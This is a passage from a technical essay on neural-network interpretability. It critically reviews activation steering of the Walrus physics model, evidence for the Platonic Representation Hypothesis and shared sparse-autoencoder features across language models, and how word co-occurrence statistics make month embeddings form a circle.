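*Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) studied Walrus, a large transformer that predicts how physical systems change. Walrus takes a series of snapshots, predicts the next one, and then uses its own predictions as input to predict later ones. It was trained on *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), a 15-terabyte collection of 16 sets of simulations. The simulated systems include exploding stars, sound travelling through a maze, particles that swim in a thick fluid, and a chemical reaction that forms patterns.

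### Finding a direction for vortices

Fear and colleagues started with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another in opposite directions. The layers can stay smooth and parallel or roll up into vortices. The Well covers 28 settings of this system, of which Fear and colleagues put 18 in a vortex group and 10 in a smooth group. They then took four steps:

1. They ran Walrus on simulations from both groups and recorded its activity $a$ at the last block before the decoder, the part that turns activity into a prediction.
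2. For each position $i$ in space and time, they standardised the activity and averaged it over each group, which gave $\mu_i$ for the vortex group and $\nu_i$ for the smooth group.
3. They subtracted one average from the other, $\Delta_i = \mu_i - \nu_i$.
4. While Walrus predicted another simulation, they added this difference to its activity,

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta\rVert^2}\,\Delta,$$

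and rescaled the result to the original size of $a$.

A positive $\alpha$ should produce vortices and a negative one should remove them. This is the same method as using the vector from false to true statements, but for fluids instead of sentences.

The two groups may differ in more than vortices. The settings combine four Reynolds numbers, which measure the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity, and seven Schmidt numbers, which determine how fast a dye spreads. The dye doesn't affect the flow, so two simulations with the same Reynolds number and the same starting conditions should have the same flow, whatever the Schmidt number. But every Reynolds number occurs in both groups, so the simulations must have differed in something else, such as the initial width of the layers or the moments Fear and colleagues selected. Those differences could also be part of $\Delta$.

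The demonstrations add to this uncertainty. Fear and colleagues removed vortices from a setting they list as smooth, and created vortices in a setting they list as already having them. Each setting covers 40 simulations with different starting conditions, so the same setting could include both smooth and vortex flows. But we can't tell how close the flow in the second demonstration was to forming vortices without the intervention.

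### Steering within shear flow

When Fear and colleagues subtracted the vortex direction with increasing strength, two prominent vortices faded until the flow was smooth and parallel. This could have happened merely because the intervention pushed Walrus's predicted changes towards zero. Walrus predicts the change from one snapshot to the next, so predicting almost no change would leave the fluid in its smooth starting state.

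They therefore also added the direction to a smooth flow. Small amounts caused slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and values of $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. Damped predictions can't explain this. But shear flow is unstable and, as Ohana and colleagues note, highly sensitive to disturbances, so other disturbances might also have made it roll up.

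The researchers found a diffusion direction by comparing Walrus's activity in two settings, one with dye spreading at 50 times the rate of the other. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. They found a speed direction by comparing Walrus's activity on every snapshot of some simulations with its activity on every second snapshot, which makes events seem to happen twice as fast. Adding this direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

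The diffusion result has a problem that the equations reveal. In The Well's shear flow, the velocity $u$, the pressure $p$ and the dye $s$ obey

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} - \nu\nabla^2 u + \nabla p = -u\cdot\nabla u, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} - D\nabla^2 s = -u\cdot\nabla s.$$

Here $\nu$ is the viscosity. The dye's rate of diffusion, $D$, appears only in the second equation, so increasing it in a real simulation blurs the dye but doesn't change the velocity or pressure. In Walrus, adding the diffusion direction also enlarged the areas of low pressure and smoothed the velocity. Fear and colleagues count the smoother gradients as an encouraging sign. But diffusion of the dye alone would not smooth the velocity, so the direction may represent something broader, perhaps blurring in general.

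### From shear flow to other fluids

Fear and colleagues next used the shear-flow directions in three other systems from The Well. The first was heated convection, in which warm fluid rises from the bottom of a layer and cool fluid sinks from the top. Adding the vortex direction made the convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The pressure changed much more than the convection itself.

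The second was a compressible gas with shock waves. When Fear and colleagues added the vortex direction, more and larger rotating features appeared, especially along the shocks, where vortices would form in a real gas. Subtracting it left fewer and smaller ones. The speed direction also transferred. Adding it made the shock fronts move faster, and subtracting it made them move slower.

How surprising this is depends on how much the systems have in common. The convection equations are

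$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} - \nu\nabla^2 u + \nabla p - b\,e_z = -u\cdot\nabla u, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} - \kappa\nabla^2 b = -u\cdot\nabla b,$$

where $b$ is the buoyancy, $\kappa$ the rate at which heat spreads and $e_z$ the upward direction. The second equation is the dye equation with different letters. The first has one new term, the upward push on warm fluid. So shear flow and convection come close to having a structure-preserving mapping, and "vortex" means the same thing in both. The gas is less similar, because it has no viscosity and its density changes, but it still has a velocity at every point and can still rotate. Transfer between these systems is more like an antonym feature that works in both English and French than an analogy between separate subjects.

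The vortex direction also may not represent rotation specifically. In convection, it made patterns appear earlier, as we would expect the speed direction to do. In the gas, the speed direction created rotating features along a shock. Vortices in shear flow take time to form, so a flow with vortices has usually developed further. The two directions might overlap a great deal, and both might partly represent something like how far a flow has developed. Fear and colleagues could have measured the angle between the two directions, but they don't report it.

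### Averaging over space

In the transfers described so far, Fear and colleagues first averaged the vortex direction over all positions:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\Delta_i,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of positions. The original $\Delta$ has a separate list of numbers for each position, whereas $\bar\Delta$ is a single list that they add everywhere. One reason was practical, since different systems have grids of different shapes. But where the grids were similar enough to use both versions, the results differed. Without averaging, both adding and subtracting the direction increased convection, and both produced large areas of high and low pressure. The high areas in one case were roughly the low areas in the other.

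A plausible explanation is that the full $\Delta$ contains a map of where the vortices were. Pressure is low in the middle of a vortex, so adding the map creates low pressure at those places. Subtracting it creates high pressure there, which is another disturbance rather than a flow without vortices. Fear and colleagues saw the same thing within shear flow, where subtracting the full direction inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it.

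Averaging discards the map and much other information. For example, fluid moves up on one side of a vortex and down on the other, so any part of Walrus's activity that simply followed the vertical velocity would cancel out. Only an overall difference between the groups can remain. That difference could measure how much rotation there is, regardless of its position or direction, which is the sort of abstract concept Fear and colleagues hoped to find. But it could also measure how blurred the picture is or how much changes between snapshots.

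In shear flow, the averaged direction at $\alpha = 0.7$ produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex than the full direction did at 0.2. However, the other quantities looked more natural, and subtracting the averaged direction did not invert the pressure, as subtracting the full direction had.

### Are the steered results physical?

Fear and colleagues describe three things Walrus might be doing when it adds a vortex to a smooth flow. It might disturb the fluid in a physically possible way and then correctly predict what follows, follow altered but consistent laws, or just make the picture look more like a vortex. They leave open which of these is happening, partly because it is hard to define a realistic result when the aim is to introduce something that should not be there.

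They are somewhat reassured that pressure and velocity change together with the dye, and that vortices appear in sensible places. But flows that start far from forming vortices need such strong steering that the pressure and vertical velocity become completely distorted, and a vortex may still not form.

Unlike text, simulations offer a way to settle this, because the correct equations are known. Researchers could run the ordinary simulation program from a steered snapshot and see whether the vortex persists. They could also check whether each predicted change satisfies the equations. A fluid's local rotation is easy to calculate from its velocity, as $\omega = \partial u_z/\partial x - \partial u_x/\partial z$, so researchers can measure whether steering increased it instead of judging by eye. Fear and colleagues report no such number for any of their experiments. Their evidence is a set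 of pictures, with each transfer based on a single data file, and they include no comparison with random directions.

### Moving blobs and spirals

The third system is the Gray–Scott reaction, which contains no moving fluid at all. It describes the concentrations of two chemicals, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t} = \delta_A\nabla^2 A - AB^2 + f(1-A), \qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial t} = \delta_B\nabla^2 B + AB^2 - (f+k)B.$$

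Chemical $B$ uses up chemical $A$ to make more of itself, fresh $A$ flows in at a rate set by $f$, and $B$ disappears at a rate set by $f + k$. Both chemicals also spread out. With different values of $f$ and $k$, the same equations produce spots, worms, mazes, spirals, bubbles or moving blobs called "gliders".

When Fear and colleagues added the averaged vortex direction to a glider simulation, the gliders turned into spirals. This was their most surprising result. They suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of "rotation" or "spiralling" that isn't tied to any particular physical system.

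If so, this concept family spans two very different domains. But the fluid itself rotates in a vortex, while only the pattern rotates in a chemical spiral. Muratov and Osipov, in *Theory of Spike Spiral Waves in a Reaction-Diffusion System*, explain how such a spiral forms in a version of the Gray–Scott model where one of the chemicals doesn't spread. A thin reaction front travels outwards and uses up the chemical it feeds on, which then slowly recovers behind it. If the front has a free end, it can curl around and keep following its own track through the recovered region.

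In Gentner's terms, a vortex and a chemical spiral share an attribute, their spiral shape, but not the relations that produce it. A vortex also winds the dye in shear flow into a spiral. Walrus, a type of network originally designed for images, receives both systems as grids of values. A shared representation of curled-up bands would explain the result as well as a shared representation of rotation would. The model would then still be reusing something across domains, but it would be a shape rather than a physical principle.

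A simpler explanation is that spirals are one of the reaction's ordinary patterns, and gliders are already close to them in $f$ and $k$. The Well's gliders have $f = 0.014$ and $k = 0.054$, and its spirals have $f = 0.018$ and $k = 0.051$. The next nearest of the six patterns, the maze, is about three times as far from the gliders. Patterns that are close in $f$ and $k$ often mix at the borders between them, as *Information geometric analysis of phase transitions in complex patterns* (2015) describes. Patterns also depend on disturbances. In *Complex Patterns in a Simple System*, Pearson began with a uniform mixture and found that patterns formed in response to disturbances that were not vanishingly small.

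The distance may be even smaller than that between The Well's two settings. *Stable localized moving patterns in the 2-D Gray-Scott model* (Munafo, 2015) reports that a wave front with free ends produces two spirals at $f = 0.014$ and $k = 0.047$, with the same diffusion rates as in The Well. The gliders have the same $f$ and differ only in $k$. From gliders to spirals, the total rate at which $B$ disappears, $f + k$, falls from 0.068 to 0.061, about 10%.

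So the vortex direction may only need to make Walrus predict that $B$ disappears a little more slowly. Many changes to its activity might do this, including ones unrelated to rotation. This is more plausible because Fear and colleagues added the direction immediately before the decoder, so within any one prediction only the decoder could respond to it. A constant addition there could act much like a small change in $f$ or $k$, repeated at every step. They chose the last block because they expected it to contain the most abstract representations, but in Claude the last layers were among the least shared between languages. Fear and colleagues suggest that earlier blocks would be worth testing.

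### Controls for the spiral result

Researchers studying language models usually try to rule out such explanations by comparing a direction with random ones. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) tests whether a reasoning direction taken from a language model improves a model that also handles images. The average score rose from 66.6 to 68.3 with the real direction, but was 66.4 with random directions of the same size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A direction must favour its own concept over a comparison concept, the comparison concept's direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. These effects must also stand out from those of shuffled or made-up concepts.

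In the Gray–Scott case, the control should steer the same glider simulations with many random directions, each the same at every position and as large as the vortex direction, and count the resulting spirals. Random directions might be too easy a comparison, since the decoder may largely ignore most of them. A harder comparison would randomly divide the 28 shear-flow settings into groups of 18 and 10 and steer with the difference between the groups' average activity. Like the vortex direction, this difference would reflect how Walrus's activity varies across real inputs. The speed and diffusion directions would also be useful controls. If they turn gliders into spirals about as often as the vortex direction does, the result is not evidence of a concept of rotation.

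Even if only the vortex direction produced spirals, it might do so because it happens to affect the removal of $B$. To help rule this out, researchers could reverse the transfer by subtracting Walrus's average activity for gliders from its average for spirals and adding the difference to a smooth shear flow. This should create vortices if the difference represents rotation in general. If it only represents slower removal of $B$, it should have no particular tendency to create them. It would also help to start from bubbles or worms, whose values of $f$ are much further from those that give spirals.

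Diffusion would make a better first test than rotation because it is the same process in both systems. The term $\nabla^2$ describes the spread of dye in shear flow and of both chemicals in the Gray–Scott reaction, so diffusion is the one concept for which the equations predict what the transfer should do. If both chemicals spread four times as fast, every pattern should become twice as wide. Fear and colleagues transferred only the vortex and speed directions and did not test diffusion.

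## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

Even if Walrus has a concept of rotation, a second network trained on the same simulations might have a different concept or none. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues conjectured in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they called universality. They studied networks that classify photographs, and their best-known example is a group of units that detect curves, which they found in several networks of different designs. But they checked only a few features this way, and testing the claim more broadly requires a way to compare whole networks.

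### Comparing two networks

We can't compare two networks' representations number by number. One network may represent an image with 768 numbers and the other with 4,096, and even in networks of the same size, the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. One solution is stitching, where researchers attach the first layers of one network to the last layers of the other through a simple adapter and check whether the combination still works. Another is to give both networks the same items and compare which ones each network places close together.

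Suppose one network looks at pictures of five animals, another reads captions for them, and each represents an animal by a single made-up number:

| | Robin | Bat | Mouse | Dolphin | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture network** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| **Caption network** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

To calculate the nearest-neighbour overlap, we list the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both networks and measure what fraction the two lists have in common. Let $k$ be 2. The robin's neighbours are the bat and the mouse in both networks, so it scores 1, and the bat and the shark also score 1. The mouse's neighbours are the bat and the robin in the picture network but the bat and the dolphin in the caption network, so it scores ½. So does the dolphin. The average is

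$$\frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1}{5} = 0.8.$$

This is less impressive than it looks, because two networks that each picked two of the other four animals at random as neighbours would score 0.5 on average.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Early comparisons of this kind looked only at computer vision (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Powerful language models made it possible to compare a network trained only on text with one trained only on images, which is a harder test because the two have no inputs in common.

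Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained networks are converging on the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the world, and networks trained on either should come to represent the world itself.

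Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks arranged photographs similarly, while weak networks varied more. They then compared language models with image networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the image networks. The overlap reached only 0.16. With $k = 10$, the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

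Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Large networks are also more likely than small ones to be able to represent the best solution, so they can converge on it, while small networks end up with different approximations. The third cause is training's bias towards simple solutions, which matters because large networks can also represent many needlessly complicated ones. This last cause looks the least secure, because ordinary training gave Kumar and colleagues' skull network a fractured representation.

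There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Consider a network that learns to tell pairs of events that happened close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together three times as often as chance would predict, the right-hand side is $\log 3 + c$, whether we count pictures or captions. A network trained on either should therefore end up with the same similarities. Colours behave roughly like this in practice. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, compared this with representations learned from text, and got approximately the arrangement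 that people perceive in both cases.

Real pictures and captions don't contain exactly the same information. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out most of what an observer sees, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how closely networks trained on them can agree, and they found that more detailed captions increased agreement. They also acknowledge that networks built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and that researchers may be steering network designs towards human-like representations.

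### Corrections for chance and sample size

Larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One reason is width. Many global similarity measures, which compare the overall arrangement of all the items, depend on how strongly the units of one network vary together with those of the other. If the networks are unrelated, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent units of variance 1, the sum of the squared covariances over $n$ items is not zero but averages

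$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Wide networks can appear similar by chance because every pair of units has a small accidental correlation, and wider networks have more pairs. Depth can also produce chance matches, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 24 and 32 layers, that means choosing the best of 768 comparisons.

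Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a permutation test, much as Lampinen and colleagues did for the family trees. They paired the pictures with the wrong captions, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the part of the real score above what the shuffled data would normally produce. On centred kernel alignment, a common global measure of similarity, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's quality and its similarity to image networks from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because the chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the network's width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

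Even the agreement about neighbours depends on there being few items. In the example with five animals, the shark and the dolphin are four apart in the caption network, and are neighbours only because nothing else is closer. If we added a trout and a goldfish, they would probably become the shark's two nearest neighbours in the caption network, while the dolphin might remain one of the two in the picture network because of its shape. The shark's score would then fall from 1 to at most ½.

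In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real networks. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia items, they looked for the ten nearest neighbours in larger and larger collections. The overlap between an image network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 when the collection contained only those 1,024 items to 0.008 when it contained 15 million. This is still far above chance, but at that size the two networks have almost no neighbours in common. The overlap between two language models, or between two image networks, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

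When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of items, agreement between pictures and text did not fall as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is agreement about broad categories.

Captions that leave out too much detail are only part of the explanation. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 51–58% of the agreement between two image networks on a measure that ranks all the distances between items, and 83–92% on centred kernel alignment, which depends mostly on a few main directions.

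The trend towards more agreement in better models is also less clear than it was in 2024. Koepke and colleagues found that, among newer language models, those with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with image networks. The trend partly continued when the researchers rated the models by tests closer to predicting text.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank criteria of agreement from loose to strict. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis is about the strictest kind of agreement, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the loose end. The hypothesis holds up in a weaker form, in which networks trained on the same kind of data agree in considerable detail, while image and language networks agree only about broad categories. Both kinds of network place a car near other cars, but an image network may put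 it next to a car in the same pose, and a language model next to a car of the same make.

### One dictionary for four language models

Overlap scores don't identify which concepts two networks share. Sparse autoencoders might, but training them repeatedly on the same network can produce a different set of features each time. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a single dictionary for four language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has between one and two billion weights.

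Each model has its own encoder, which translates its activity into the dictionary's 32,768 entries, and its own decoder, which translates the entries back into activity. At each point in a text, the system selects 128 entries using all the models' encoders together. For half of training, it instead uses one randomly picked model's encoder to select the entries for every model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Training rewards the system for rebuilding each model's activity from its own entries and from those of the other models.

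The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. When entries were selected for each model independently, 59 of the 128 were the same across all four models on average, compared with about 3 by chance. A typical entry's strength in one model had a correlation of 0.79 with its strength in another. When Ognev and colleagues trained separate dictionaries and matched their entries afterwards, the typical correlation was about 0.45.

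Some of this agreement comes from the training, which pushes the models towards it. A better test is to train the dictionary on three models, freeze it, and then attach the fourth by training only an encoder and a decoder. The frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much of the variation in the attached models as their own dictionaries would have. But the new encoder learns to make the same choices as the original three, so the test shows that the fourth model has the same information in an easily readable form. It is weaker evidence that the model had already divided that information into the same concepts.

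Features that the models share can still differ in what they do. Steering with the same shared feature did move all four models towards the same concept at matched strengths, and a given feature made similar words more likely in each model. Features that only detect a particular token never steered the models. Ognev and colleagues also scored how strongly features relate to a model's inputs and outputs. Between models, the scores had average correlations of 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs, so the researchers describe the functional agreement as partial. This fits Opiełka and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a relation in a stable way without relying on that representation to produce its answer.

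Ognev and colleagues also checked whether the sharing depends on the text. They trained and first measured the dictionary on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, then measured it again on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data. The results hardly changed. However, this test varied only the text used for measurement. The dictionary, the four language models and the models' training data stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether models trained on different text would have the same features.

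### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models provide a comparison that depends less on human writing. In December 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty of them in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some represent a molecule as a string of symbols, some as a graph of atoms and bonds, and some as atoms in three-dimensional space. Others process proteins.

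On inputs similar to their training data, strong models represented matter in similar ways, while weak models each represented it differently. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the more accurate ones had more similar representations. The models use such different input formats that a shared type of architecture is unlikely to explain all of this agreement. The data are less independent than the architectures, because chemists choose which molecules to study and which calculations to run on them.

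The convergence did not extend to structures very different from the training data, where nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that contained little information. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models haven't yet learned a universal representation of matter. It also shows that a high similarity score is not enough to establish that networks have learned the same concepts, since they can become alike by losing the same distinctions.

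### What theory adds

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a theorem about when networks have to agree. It concerns two kinds of agreement between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of one into that of the other, $z^B = Tz^A + a$. They are strongly aligned if each unit of one corresponds to a single unit of the other, apart from a change of scale.

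For example, let network A have two units with activities $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let network B's units be $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. These layers are weakly but not strongly aligned. Both networks then apply a rectifier. A's outputs, $\max(0, z_1)$ and $\max(0, z_2)$, bend where $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 0$. B's outputs bend where $z_1 = -z_2$ or $z_1 = z_2$. A linear map can't move a bend, so the next layers of A and B can't be weakly aligned if they use these units. If two successive layers are both weakly aligned, the units that the task uses in the first layer must match one to one. If the task must use at least $m$ of the $d$ units in that layer, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units will match.

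Yamins and Nayebi also prove that weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through all earlier layers. They conclude that some convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable on hard tasks.

These results apply to networks that have similar architectures, solve the same sufficiently hard task and are minimal, which roughly means that they have no more units than the task requires. Lampinen and colleagues' letter networks had more units than they needed, and they learned the same task with different internal structures. Large language models are hardly minimal either.

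Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, instead studies the model a network may contain of its environment. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. One simple example alternates between the outputs 0 and 1 as long as it receives the action "continue". It needs only two states, but a four-state machine can behave identically, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the two-state machine.

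Transducers with the same behaviour can't always be reduced to one smallest machine like this. Cifuentes shows that some simple behaviours have implementations with no common reduced form, even if we allow approximate matches. So we can't rely on such a reduction to conclude that networks that make the same predictions have a common core.

A stronger result holds for two restricted kinds of transducer, linear and predictive. Under some further conditions, the smallest machines for nearly the same behaviour have nearly the same structure. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors, and the internal numbers that act as probabilities can be negative. In a predictive transducer, the current state, the action and the output determine the next state. Earlier experiments have found signs of predictive states in neural networks. Cifuentes suspects that networks favour linear transducers because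 network activity already consists of vectors, but knows of no experiment that has found one.

Like the natural latent theorem, these results assume that the learners already agree on a task or a set of predictions. They don't show that training will produce minimal networks or the right kind of transducer.

### From agreement to naturalness

Even if separate networks agree on a concept, it may be a human convention, like the twelve-month year. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks trained on text, images and sound share much structure, but they reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. It could also come from the algorithms that turn data into vectors, the way human brains process information, or the particular environments in which people on Earth produce all the data.

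*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test accounts for accidental correlations, but it can't detect a common human source. If people decide both what to photograph and what to write about it, their choices affect which pictures and captions belong together. Shuffling the pairs removes this influence along with any influence of the world, so the test can't distinguish between them.

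The detailed agreement between language models is weak evidence that their shared concepts are natural, because these models learn from much the same text. The broad agreement between image and language networks is better evidence, though it may partly reflect overlapping material on the internet.

The lack of finer agreement doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. If we treat a picture and its caption as the two parts of a system, a natural latent has to be recoverable from either one. Both usually indicate that the subject is a car, but few captions indicate the angle it was photographed from. So the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a language model to sort cars by angle.

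Nearest-neighbour overlap also can't distinguish a network that shares structure between domains from one that doesn't. Suppose networks A and B both represent the months and the clock hours as two circles of radius 1. In A, the circles have the same centre but lie in directions at right angles to each other. In B, they are parallel and two units apart, with March directly below three o'clock. In both networks, the closest neighbours of each month or hour are the ones next to it on its own circle. But B can use one representation of "two steps on" for both domains, while A needs a separate one for each.

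In both networks, adjacent months are about 0.52 apart, as are adjacent hours, and no month is closer than 1.4 to any hour. The two nearest neighbours of March are therefore February and April in both A and B, and each of the other 23 items also has the same two nearest neighbours in both. The overlap between the networks is therefore 1, the maximum, even though only one of them shares structure between months and hours.

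A stricter measure that compares all the distances would distinguish A from B, because March is closer to three o'clock than to nine o'clock in B but equally far from both in A. But it would also give a perfect score to two copies of A, even though neither connects the domains.

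## How can shared structure appear without a natural abstraction?

Months and hours can form matching circles in a network that doesn't connect them. The circles also tell us little about their own origin. When two domains look alike inside a network, there are at least four explanations that compete with the natural abstraction hypothesis:

- The likeness may come from the statistics of text. Writers mention January near February more often than near August, which is enough to arrange the months in a circle.
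- People may have made the analogy already. English speakers say that electricity flows in a current, so a network could learn from our vocabulary to treat wires like pipes.
- The network's architecture or training may economise. A network that is short of room may store two things along one direction because this saves space.
- The measuring tool may create the likeness. A sparse autoencoder could have one entry for the word "field" in both physics and farming, and a researcher could mistake this entry for a shared concept.

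Several of these explanations can apply to the same finding. The explanation from text statistics is also more compatible with natural abstraction than it may seem.

### Why the months form a circle

Word embeddings are an older, simpler kind of language model that gives each word a single list of numbers. They learn only from co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often words appear near one another. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle of months from these counts.

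Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. The important quantity is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Training a word embedding roughly amounts to choosing a list $w_i$ for each word so that $w_i \cdot w_j$ is close to $M_{ij}$.

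Now suppose that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between months $i$ and $j$, so that January and March have the same value as May and July. Each row of $M$ is then the row above shifted one place to the right. This makes $M$ a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors (the patterns that the matrix only stretches or shrinks) are always sines and cosines.

The four seasons are a small enough cycle to work through by hand. Let $M$ be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones (these values are made up). In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

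$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by the pattern $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ in the first row, $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ in the second, −0.8 in the third and 0 in the fourth, which is the original pattern times 0.8. $M$ also multiplies the pattern $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ by 0.8. These two patterns are the cosine and sine of an angle that advances a quarter turn each season. The remaining patterns are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which $M$ multiplies by 2.2, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which it multiplies by 0.2.

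The embedding gives each season one coordinate per pattern. To calculate it, we scale the pattern to length 1 and multiply by the square root of its factor. The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so we can ignore it. The others are

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cosine** | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| **Sine** | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| **Alternating** | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

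The first two rows place the seasons in order around a circle. The third row bends the circle slightly into a saddle, and Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle in the embeddings of the months.

The circle dominates here because neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones. If writers mostly contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, the alternating pattern would have the largest factor of the three, and the clearest division would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

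The twelve months work the same way, with more waves. In English Wikipedia, $M$ falls roughly exponentially as the interval between two months grows, which makes the slowest waves the strongest. The months therefore form a circle when plotted on their two main coordinates. Karkada and colleagues' formula fits the shape of the months in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. But the proof covers only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is an observation.

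The exceptions also fit the theory. The embedding of "May" lies off the circle because the word is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves back towards the circle when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Years form an open curve instead of a circle, with kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles cover.

### A circle without the months' own counts

If the circle came only from sentences such as "open from January to March", it should disappear without them. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting $M$ to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited only the counts for pairs of months, so the counts of months with other words did not change. With 1,000 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months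 still formed a circle in the right order.

The order of the months can still be recovered from how often they appear with other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the reverse. Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months, and still recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

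They explain this with a latent variable, the time of year $t$. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ when it is most common, and its probability varies around its average:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once we know the time of year, then averaging over the year gives

$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big),$$

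where $K$ measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The co-occurrence of two words depends only on the interval between their seasons, which is what the derivation of the circle had to assume.

This also explains why deleting the months' own counts has so little effect. With $N$ seasonal words, the factors of the main seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$. The deletion changes only $12 \times 12 = 144$ entries whatever $N$ is, so its effect on the main waves becomes negligible as $N$ grows.

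### Is a circle from statistics an artefact?

A sceptic can take this result to show that the model has no concept of the year and has only learned word counts, and that any other system that factorised the same counts would produce the same circle.

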